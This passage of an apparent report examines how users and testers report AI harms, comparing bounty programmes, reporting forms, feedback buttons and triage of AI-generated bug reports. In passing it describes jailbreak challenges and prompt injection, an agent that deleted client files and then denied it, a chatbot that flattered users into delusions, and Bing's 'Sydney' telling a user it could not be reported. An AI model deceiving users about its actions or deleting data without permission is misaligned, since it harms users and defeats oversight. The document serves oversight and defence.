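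That challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two. Anthropic judged one to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. It paid $55,000 in total, with $20,000 for the universal jailbreak, $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight questions, and $25,000 shared between the other two. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* calls the winners four teams, although three were individuals and one was a pair.

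Anthropic paid only about $15 per hour of testing, and more than 330 participants received nothing. The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have to find that out by trying to follow the instructions.

Even with fixed questions, marking involved some judgement. A Claude model graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Staff also had to decide which successful methods were general enough to count as universal.

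Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 assesses a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker beyond the tools already available, instead of using a list of questions. The programme's severity scale has the same basis. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* used the same principle, and excluded answers to harmful questions if those answers were already available online.

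Ordinary complaints about Claude's replies don't belong in any of these programmes. Anthropic asked people who wrote to its separate mailbox to include enough detail to replicate the issue, and offered them no reward.

### Security faults in Google's and Microsoft's products

Google pays for attacks on its AI products that affect security. For example, it will pay up to $20,000 for a way to use a flagship product such as Gemini to change a victim's data or account. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that bonuses can raise the total to $30,000. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions, while the forum essay says that Google will pay for harmful actions that result from them. These accounts can both be right if Google pays for a prompt injection only when it leads to a harmful action.

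In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google said that a reward programme was not the "right format" for problems with content. It wants people to report those through each product's feedback tools and to include the model, the context and other technical details. Its reward programme is meant to attract reports about security and abuse, and to pay for them promptly.

The money seems to attract skilled people. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports about Google's AI products and earned over $400,000, or very roughly $5,700 per report. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the total for all AI-related reports at $890,000. The faults reported to Google may well have been more serious than those OpenAI rewarded at $250 each, but a professional tester would probably consider the difference in pay when choosing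 which programme to work on.

Microsoft pays according to the type of fault, its severity and the quality of the report. A critical code injection earns $30,000 with a good report and $10,000 with a poor one. Reports must also include the conversation ID, which anyone can get by typing a short command into the chat. Microsoft doesn't pay for reports of harmful content, and for a related product it also excludes false statements. People can still report such content through the security team's portal by selecting "AI derived harm".

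### Bounties for bias

Twitter's contest is the best-documented attempt to pay for reports of ordinary harm. In 2020 users complained that its tool for cropping photographs in previews favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter studied the problem and published the results. It then released the model and its code and gave outsiders one week to find harms that its researchers had missed.

Kucenko and colleagues report that four judges gave each entry points for the type of harm. Unintentional harms earned more than those that required a doctored image. Denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, mental health or finances. The judges then multiplied the points according to the severity of the harm, the number of people affected, the strength of the evidence and several other criteria.

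Entrants to the contest found several biases in Twitter's image-cropping tool. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated realistic faces with different features and found that the tool favoured people who looked slim, young and light-skinned. HALT AI, which came second, found that the tool sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic, and Vincenzo di Cicco found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. Another entry, *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, used photographs of homes at different income levels and found a bias towards cheap rooms but expensive objects.

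Kulynych admitted there was "not enough time for rigor" and thought this was good. A company that accepts a plausible hint can start investigating early rather than wait for proof, which may leave the fault in place for years. This is a strong argument for accepting the Romanian nurse's report, even though it includes only one screenshot.

The scoring would have been less favourable to her because, although denigration carried some of the highest marks, the judges also gave more to harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, objected that this weighting discourages people from looking for harms to small groups. It also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores and for giving nothing to the users whose complaints had started the investigation.

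Twitter took little risk with its bounty. Its spokesperson said it had already mostly removed the cropping algorithm, according to Hi-Network (2021), so new findings could do little damage to the business. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch said the tool was unimportant compared with the algorithms that select posts and advertisements, which remained closed. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in late 2024, Twitter was still the only company to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool, although Forrester, a market research firm, had predicted that many major companies would offer them in 2022.

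The US Defense Department's 2024 bounty was closer to how people normally use a chatbot. Participants didn't need to write code. They talked to an open-source language model and looked for discrimination that could matter to the department. The prizes totalled $24,000. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

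Humane Intelligence set more technical tasks. In its first challenge, beginners looked for gaps in a set of test prompts and wrote five new prompts for each category they thought was missing. Staff scored the new prompts on their variety and on how many bad outputs they produced. Advanced participants built software to predict whether a prompt would cause a bad output. Later challenges concerned extremist images and sites for planting trees. Kucenko and colleagues found that the winners of these and other bias bounties mostly had quantitative backgrounds, even when anyone could enter. Humane Intelligence has since planned to move to Zindi, a platform for data science contests, partly to lower costs and standardise the scoring.

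A bias bounty can be almost entirely automated. Globus-Harris and colleagues designed one for models that make predictions, as summarised by Kucenko and colleagues. An entrant submits a group of people for whom the model does badly and a better model for that group. Software tests the submission on data the entrant has not seen. If the new model is better, the software combines it with the old one to reduce errors for the group without increasing them elsewhere.

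The payment depends on how large the group is and how much its error rate falls. For instance, if the group is 2% of the population and its error rate falls by 10 percentage points, the overall error rate falls by 0.2 points. Errors can't fall below zero, so the organiser can limit the total payout in advance. In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated methods did better than teams that relied on automated methods alone.

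Under this design, every accepted report can be checked and comes with a fix, but the design only works where there is a correct answer to predict, such as whether someone repaid a loan. The nurse's question has no equivalent list of correct answers. The design also pays less for reports about small groups, and it can't find bias caused by people missing from the data.

### Which of the four reports would qualify

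Suppose that each of the four sample reports concerned the product in question, and that the bias bounties covered chatbots.

| Programme | Sister | Developer | Nurse | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | No | Possibly | No | No |
| OpenAI, biology | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Anthropic, cyber | No | No | No | Possibly |
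| Google, AI products | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft, Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Twitter's bias contest | No | No | With more evidence | No |
| Humane Intelligence's first challenge | No | No | With more evidence | No |

The professional tester has the best chance, but only if the forbidden requests were about the right subject. Getting answers to 43 of 50 requests would also not satisfy a rule that the prompt must work on every question. If each question independently had an 86% chance of working, the prompt would work on all five of OpenAI's current questions about 47% of the time and on all ten of the 2025 questions about 22% of the time. The tester could try again or apply for a partial award. At OpenAI, though, the secrecy agreement would make it hard to get the public credit that the tester also wants.

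OpenAI might pay the developer whose agent deleted a folder of client files and then denied it. The harm is plausible and material, and according to the forum essay, the programme covers agents that act without the user's proper understanding or mislead the user. The developer would still have to show that the agent's behaviour was more than a fluke. Google and Microsoft would probably reject the report because no attacker was involved.

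The nurse would have needed more examples for either of the bias contests, and Twitter's also required code. The Defense Department's contest would have suited her better, since she just had to chat, but it was open only to people in the United States.

No programme would pay the sister. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they create "direct paths to user harm", and losing his job and friends harmed her brother. But in the same clause OpenAI also asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and she can't say what it should change to stop a chatbot from encouraging someone over four months.

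### Reasons for a narrow scope, and its cost

With a clear pass mark, participants know what they have to do and the lab can reply quickly. Anthropic said it made its May 2025 bounty invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback. Bias is harder to define. Kucenko and colleagues point out that a loose definition confuses participants, while a strict one excludes harms nobody anticipated. The difference seems to be one of degree, since people also had to use judgement when marking Anthropic's challenge.

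Labs also prefer findings they can fix, as OpenAI explained when it left model safety out of its first bounty in 2023. It added that investigating such problems took a great deal of specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. But this preference doesn't explain very well which findings labs pay for. Anthropic pays for new universal jailbreaks because they help it improve its classifiers, though it says the classifiers may never stop every one. Reports like the nurse's could help a lab improve its training in the same way. An early proposal for AI bounties, which Kucenko and colleagues describe, would have paid for valuable information even where no fix was available.

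The strongest reason for a narrow scope is cost. In the earlier example of a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, the lab received 17 real reports a day of one failure. Paying $250 for each would cost about $1.6 million a year, and far less if the lab paid only the first person to report a given fault, as Anthropic's security bounty does. The lab would spend much more on the staff needed to find those 17 reports among 1,700 others. A narrow scope gives it a reason to close most of the others quickly.

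The narrow scope also affects what people look for. In February 2025 outsiders spent 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons, a subject on which even one failure could be catastrophic. No lab's programme gives them a comparable reason to test health advice in Romanian or to have long conversations with a chatbot about its consciousness. Kulynych similarly argued about Twitter that some algorithms do harm because they work as their makers intended, and that the company may see no bug to pay for.

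Excluding ordinary harms from a paid programme seems reasonable if people can report them elsewhere. The nurse isn't asking for money, and the sister mainly wants the conversations to stop. But the unpaid routes can be just as hard for them to use. Anthropic asked that reports to its mailbox include enough detail to replicate the problem, which the sister can't supply from two photographs. Google's feedback tools are inside the product, and she can't log in to her brother's account.

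A lab could still run occasional contests on ordinary harms without opening a permanent bounty to everyone. Starting from the nurse's complaint, for example, it might pay people for a month to find demeaning health advice in languages its staff rarely test. Native speakers could chat with the model, as the Defense Department's participants did, and the lab could require the remark to appear in a set number of new conversations. The budget would be fixed, and the testers would gather the evidence the nurse lacks. A contest would be much less suitable for the sister's complaint, because testers would have to spend months talking themselves into a delusion, and nobody should pay them to do that.

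## Reporting channels and the questions a form should ask

The bounties exclude most ordinary harms, so people have to report those through unpaid channels. Some of these channels send the lab the whole conversation, while others send only what the user thinks to write.

### The routes open to users

| Route | What the company receives | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | A vote, perhaps a category and a comment, and sometimes the whole conversation | Earlier conversations, and what happened to the user afterwards |
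| Report button on a shared conversation | The shared conversation and a reason | Anything the account holder didn't share |
| Web form | A description and links | The model's version and settings |
| Support chat | A description, sometimes with a request ID | A reader who deals with model behaviour |
| Safety mailbox | Whatever the sender writes or attaches | Details the sender didn't know to include |
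| Bounty platform | Steps that reproduce the fault | Most harms that involve no attacker |
| Public post | Quotations or screenshots, and other users' comments | Settings, and often a reader at the company |

The thumbs-down button is usually the easiest reporting channel to reach. In ChatGPT, a user taps it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI. In Anthropic's business products, a vote sends the whole conversation, the model settings and the user's preferences, as Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains. The vote doesn't send raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, so if hidden instructions in one of those files misled the model, Anthropic might receive the bad reply without the instructions that caused it.

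Anthropic also separates this feedback from the user's identity and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. That protects privacy, but it would hide a problem that built up over four months of separate chats, as may have happened to the brother.

Votes can also reward harmful behaviour, because users sometimes like it. Frik and colleagues recount that a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that OpenAI partly blamed a training signal that used thumbs votes. The brother would probably have given a thumbs-up to the reply that called his theory a breakthrough.

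His sister has fewer options because the account isn't hers. She could report a shared conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, but he would have to create the public link first. She could also fill in OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*. The form requests links to the content where available and, if the sender thinks the content is illegal, the specific law, but she has no link and probably can't name a law.

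The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to write harmful responses about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst. The form tells senders to expect an acknowledgement, but CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that OpenAI sent only one reply within two weeks, and it didn't identify the report it was answering. The test can't show whether anyone read the other reports, and sending 20 from one account in a day may have looked unusual.

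Support chat failed Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had made mathematical breakthroughs. When he tried to report this, the chatbot told him that OpenAI's safety and moderation teams would review the session, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review. Brooks also wrote to the support team about the severe psychological effect on him. Futurism reports that the replies became increasingly generic and included advice on changing the name the chatbot called him. Adler told Fortune (2025) that people hope there are "humans watching the system and catching the worst edge cases".

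Support chat can be hard to find even for developers. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes an error message with instructions to contact the help site if the safety system had wrongly rejected a request. The developer found no form there. Another user explained that the request ID should be sent through a chat widget in the corner of the page.

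Email would suit the nurse better. Anthropic invites people to write to its safety mailbox about "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses", which would cover the remark about Roma parents. But her email wouldn't include the model's version or settings unless she knew to add them.

### The "Sidney" post

An accurate report can still fail if nobody who receives it knows what to do with it. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sidney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes how the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sofia. It told her "You cannot report me to anyone" when she warned that she might report it.

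Gupta had named the chatbot, explained what triggered its behaviour and quoted its replies. The customer service representative who answered wasn't sure what the post meant and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely.

Less than three months later, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that behaved in much the same way. It told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, then wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

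Nobody has independently confirmed Gupta's quotations, but Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. A better form would have helped only a little, since her post already contained most of what an engineer needed to start investigating. The representative needed to know that Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India, and which team to tell. The thread's title spelled the name "Sidney", so a search for the code name "Sydney" might have missed it. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

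### Twelve reporting systems compared

To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, including an OECD framework that doesn't yet have a public form. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. These included nine people at AI developers, as well as security researchers who used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found.

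The number of fields ranged from 7 to 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The table shows eight of the 12 systems, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, web form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
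| Anthropic, vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues identified five problems:

- Many AI researchers didn't know the channels existed or which one to use.
- The systems accept different kinds of flaw and sort them into categories that don't match.
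- They collect different information and often omit details that staff need for triage.
- Organisations seldom pass a report on to others whose products may have the same flaw.
- Few systems tell people what to do about sexual images of children.

Some of the missing details would be easy to request. The experts who receive reports said it was critical to know whether the sender had already made the flaw public or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

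OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that reviewers sometimes found a different violation from the one the sender of a report had selected. A lab that routes reports by the sender's chosen category alone will therefore send some to the wrong team.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw and has eight steps. It opens with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. A yes to the last question stops the ordinary submission.

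The other two answers determine which of four kinds of report the sender completes: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard (a danger that has not yet caused harm). The tester, who has a working jailbreak but no victim, would report a vulnerability and see questions about attackers. The developer whose files disappeared would report an incident and could skip those questions.

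The sender then gives contact details, which are optional, and identifies the AI system. Six core fields are required: an identifier for the sender (not necessarily a name), the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The form can show up to 30 fields, with further questions appearing only when relevant. For example, a sender who selects psychological harm can then choose harassment, abuse or intimidation. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, a session ID, evidence files and plans to publish.

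The experts' feedback led to several changes in the form. Researchers pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but a great deal to society, so the form has separate severity ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. Longpre and colleagues also added definitions for technical terms, an "unknown" option for the model, and the word "potential" before "policy violations", because the original label seemed to imply that the sender had done something wrong.

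In the last step, the sender can download the report as a file in which every answer has a standard label. A recipient's software can sort these reports by model or type of harm without a person retyping them. The site suggests recipients based on the answers, and the sender chooses among them. If the nurse suspected several chatbots had the same fault, she could send one report to all their makers, to CERT/CC and to an incident database. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report by default, so she could also download and send it herself.

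Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up triage. The people who tried it by reporting real flaws were security researchers, so it is also unclear how well a nurse or a worried relative could use it. Sending a report to several organisations at once saves the sender time, but a mistaken report would then take up time at all of them.

### What users do with feedback buttons

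Frik and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay to study feedback tools. They looked at 40 products with generative AI features and found feedback tools in 32, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal experts, each rated three of 12 tools against 11 criteria. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a prototype feedback tool while imagining that an AI feature had given them, for example, a biased or offensive answer.

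Some feedback tools appeared only when the user hovered over a reply or pressed and held it. Labels could be cryptic, such as "being lazy" or "overactive refusal". Options for reporting harm or bias were sometimes absent or hidden in a submenu, and the mobile and web versions of a product often differed. Most products didn't explain who would see the feedback or what data would go with it.

Test users readily chose the thumbs buttons for unhelpful answers, but some with a more serious problem skipped them and searched the menus for a way to report it. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend visible thumbs buttons and a separate "Report a problem" option.

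Frik and colleagues recommend offering six to eight ready-made categories, including "Other", and letting users select several. Comments should be optional. The wording should be plain, since test users took "unsafe" to mean mainly physical danger. The researchers suggest "Inappropriate or harmful" instead, and advise companies to keep such categories even if people rarely select them. The closing message should thank the user without promising a personal reply.

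They advise including screenshots only if the categories, comments and session record don't explain the problem. Most test users thought screenshots could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't bother to send one. If a company needs them, the product should capture the image automatically and let the user edit it. This advice makes sense when the product can attach the session, but it doesn't work for the sister, who has only her photographs.

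The study is a limited guide to serious harm. Its 13 test users were imagining faults in shopping features, and two of the four authors worked for eBay. But if people have trouble finding the right button in an interview about feedback, they will probably have more trouble when they are upset.

### Why the transcript matters more than the questionnaire

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version a user was using, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Someone might use Claude on its website, through its API or inside a product such as Cursor. Most forms include a field only for the model's name. The product usually already has the other details and can attach them to the report more accurately than a user could type them.

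In early 2026, for example, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which made the code worse.

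The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The company credited its fixes to people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

A long questionnaire would probably not have uncovered the bug, because users couldn't see that the reasoning was missing and few would have thought to mention that they had taken a long break. In a related exchange on the forum Hacker News, an engineer working on the problem, bcherny, read five transcripts using feedback IDs that a user had posted. The transcripts showed that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. That suggested a cause, although one user who tried the proposed workaround still got poor answers.

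These were complaints about quality, but the same records would also help a lab investigate harmful behaviour. The developer's log shows which command deleted the files. If the report also included the settings, the lab could check whether the agent had permission to delete files without asking.

The report should also record the chatbot's memory, meaning any notes it keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. Suppose the brother's chatbot had saved a note that he was about to publish a major discovery. A transcript of one evening might show the chatbot praising his theory but not the note that had influenced its replies. An engineer who ran the same messages on a fresh account might get a much more sceptical reply and wrongly close the report.

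Even with a transcript, a form needs questions about who was harmed and whether the harm is continuing. The transcript doesn't show what happened outside the chat, such as the isolation that relatives often notice.

### Consent and anonymity

A transcript may contain a patient's details, a client's files or months of private conversation. The user should be able to see what the product will send and remove parts of it before deciding whether to send it. Frik and colleagues found that some products had already submitted the user's vote by the time they showed a privacy notice. Many test users expected a report to include the conversation, but only two mentioned that it might include other data, such as their location or purchase history.

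Claude Code's satisfaction survey is better designed. It records only a rating, and a separate question may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* in 2025, the tool's bug command sent the full conversation, including code, and could also open a public report on GitHub. A developer with client files would want to know both facts before using the command.

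Permission to investigate should also be separate from permission to train. By default, Anthropic doesn't train its models on business customers' conversations, but it may train on any they send as feedback. An administrator can turn off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for a whole organisation, but doing so to keep the company's data out of training also stops staff from using them to report harm. A form could avoid this with separate boxes for investigation, training, and sharing with other companies.

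The sister can agree to send her own photographs, but she can't consent to the lab reading her brother's other conversations. The lab would need his permission or some other justification.

Anonymity makes a report harder to follow up but may encourage people who fear embarrassment or retaliation to send one. Frik and colleagues tested a switch that would remove the user's ID. Most people weren't very concerned about being identified, a few doubted that the switch would work, and others thought it was for requesting a reply. Someone describing a conversation about suicide may be more concerned than someone reporting a shopping assistant, who has little to hide. A lab could give anonymous senders a private report number so they can check for follow-up questions and add evidence later.

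### Sexual images of children

Reports of sexual images of children need a separate route because possessing or sending such an image may be a crime, even for someone who only wants to report it. An ordinary form with an upload box could lead someone to break the law. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

FLARE-AI refers these senders to specialist authorities. Child safety experts said the evidence could go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. They also wanted the warning to appear under several categories, since one person might choose "sexualization" and another "harms to children". AI developers wanted a second check just before submission to confirm that the sender had attached no such material.

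If the form turned everyone away, the developer might never learn that its model was producing these images. The child safety experts therefore recommended a second report without the prompts or images. Some also wanted to remove the free-text boxes, leaving only the name of the model and a note that someone had raised the risk. That seems the better design, because the developer could start investigating while the authorities dealt with the evidence.

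### A completed form

The nurse's report might look like this on a form that combined FLARE-AI's opening questions with an automatic attachment. She opens the form from a "Report a problem" link under the Romanian reply. Only the first four answers are required.

| Question or item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Does this involve sexual images of a child? | No |
| Has it already harmed someone? | Yes |
| Could someone misuse it deliberately? | Don't know |
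| What went wrong? | "I asked how to explain the vaccination schedule to a Roma family. The answer included a demeaning remark about Roma parents." |
| What should the model have done? | "Explained the schedule politely, as it did in English." |
| How often have you seen this? | "Once. I have asked once in each language." |
| Is anyone in danger now? | No |
| Conversations | The Romanian one, attached automatically, and the English one, which she selected |
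| Technical details, attached automatically | Time, country, app, model version and settings |
| Memory, attached automatically | On, with one saved note: "Works as a nurse" |
| May we investigate with these records? | Yes |
| May we train models on them? | No |
| May we share them with other AI companies? | Yes, without my name |
| Have you made this public? | No |
| Contact | An email address, for one message about the outcome |

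She has typed only three short answers and an address. The reviewer can read the original Romanian, compare the two replies and test the same version of the model with and without the saved note, almost none of which would have been possible with her screenshot alone.

The sister would need access to the same form without an account. She would answer yes to the questions about harm and danger, upload her two photographs and mark the version and settings as unknown. The product would have nothing to attach, so she would have to describe the harm in her own words. If the form required a link to the conversation, she couldn't submit it.

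## Filtering a flood of reports without losing the real ones

If the sister can submit a form without an account or a transcript, so can people with nothing real to report. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab receives 10,000 reports a day and 100 describe a real failure. At five minutes each, reading all 10,000 would take about 833 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 104 people.

Suppose a lab receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 are real. An automatic filter that catches 90% of the real reports and wrongly passes 5% of the rest would forward 585, which six people could read. Only 90 of those, fewer than one in six, would be real, even though the filter is fairly accurate, because the other reports outnumber the real ones 99 to 1 before filtering. The lab would discard the remaining 9,415 reports unread, including ten real ones.

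The lab could add a second filter with the same error rates as the first. If this filter checks the 585 forwarded reports, staff read only 106, but the lab misses 19 real ones. If it checks the discarded reports instead, it recovers nine of the ten real ones that the first filter missed, but staff read 1,064 reports in total.

Staff could also read a random sample of the discarded reports. One person reading 100 a day would find a real one about every nine days. That would recover very few reports, but it would help staff notice if the filter got worse. If the filter began to miss half the real reports, the same person would find one about every two days. A targeted sample would recover more. If five of the ten missed reports were among 500 discards in languages other than English, reading 100 of those a day would find about one a day.

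| Design | Reports staff read | Real ones found | Real ones missed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 833 |
| One filter | 585 | 90 | 10 | 49 |
| Second filter on forwarded reports | 106 | 81 | 19 | 9 |
| Second filter on discarded reports | 1,064 | 99 | 1 | 89 |
| One filter and 100 random discards | 685 | 90 | 10 | 57 |
| One filter and 100 targeted discards | 685 | 91 | 9 | 57 |

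The rows with two filters apply only if the filters make unrelated mistakes. Two language models that both favour fluent English would probably miss many of the same reports. The second filter would be more useful if it used different evidence. For example, the first could read the report's text and the second could rerun the attached prompt.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented flood of reports hit curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Manufacturers build it into phones, cars and televisions, and *The pressure*, by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Stenberg still leads the small team of maintainers who review code changes and handle reports.

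curl opened a bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Even in the early years, most reports were wrong. Of the 415 that had arrived by about the start of 2024, 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar. The other two thirds described neither. The confirmed rate, meaning the share of reports that turn out to describe a real problem within scope, was therefore about 15%. This was tolerable because the bad reports were usually easy to recognise.

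Language models made false reports harder to recognise. In December 2023 a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a memory error in curl, in good English and with a proposed fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, read the code three times without finding the error, and closed the case that afternoon after a series of questions. In May 2025 someone reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and attached output from a debugger. Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the function named in the report didn't exist and the debugger output was fake.

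From 2025, fewer than 5% of reports were confirmed. Stenberg added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had. Banning people didn't work well either, since they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

Several people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with genuine findings. Instead, curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent vulnerabilities.

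curl also left HackerOne for GitHub, which hosts its code. The number of reports fell substantially, but GitHub was poorly suited to handling them. It sent the full text of confidential reports by email, and it had no way to publish invalid reports or tag them for later counting. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

The number of reports then rose again, but this time most of them were good. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the confirmed rate at 15–16% and the volume at about double that of 2025. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, posting as bagder, told a reader that the project had changed nothing and that the tooling had changed.

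He is probably at least partly right. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. But curl had also stopped paying and changed platforms twice within a few months, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

### When the reports are real

Good reports take more time than bad ones. For each confirmed vulnerability, someone at curl has to write a fix, work out when the fault first appeared and write an advisory. By May this work took up almost all of Stenberg's days. A filter that caught every bad report would have removed nearly all the reports in 2025 but far fewer in 2026.

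The curl maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports. They felt relieved within days, and their paying customers seemed unworried, but they couldn't tell whether attackers had benefited. By October they had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for publication. One was serious enough for them to bring the next release forward, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

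Anthropic runs a scanning service that curl had asked to join. On 5 November the service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that only four described no problem. Even so, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. The project has been raising its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. Since 26 October it has also asked people to submit all but the most serious reports publicly, so that volunteers can help assess them.

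HackerOne described a similar problem when it paused payments from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source software. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the company said the balance between finding faults and being able to fix them had shifted.

AI labs could well see the same change. A tester with a good agent could search for misbehaviour and send in hundreds of transcripts overnight, most of them genuine and many trivial. The lab would need more people who can investigate and fix behaviour, and a published threshold below which it records a report without investigating it. A better filter wouldn't help much, because most of the reports would be genuine.

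Google still says noise is its main problem. In March 2026 its engineers wrote that AI-generated reports were flooding its reward programme for open-source software. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) says that Google first demanded stronger proof of memory errors in its most important projects. In April Google ended rewards and credit for vulnerabilities in the less important ones. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the projects themselves, though it still accepts reports about how it builds and distributes the software.

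Google said it paused its open-source bug bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

This seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote that autumn that "slop" had practically disappeared at curl. Google was still paying and curl wasn't, which might explain the difference. But the two accounts may also describe similar inboxes in different words. At a confirmed rate of 15%, 85 of every 100 reports to curl are still not vulnerabilities. About 43 of those 85 describe ordinary bugs, which Stenberg considers useful. Google's engineers had complained about this kind of report because the coding errors were real but had little effect on security. A low confirmed rate is also normal. *Incentives and Outcomes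 in Bug Bounties* (2025), which analyses Google's own data, found that most reports to its reward programmes don't lead to a product bug.

A lab should therefore count at least three kinds of outcome: failures within scope, real problems outside it, and reports that turn out not to describe a real problem. If it recorded the nurse's complaint about a Romanian answer as "invalid" because the lab handles bias elsewhere, its share of confirmed reports would make users look less reliable than they are.

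### Grouping duplicates

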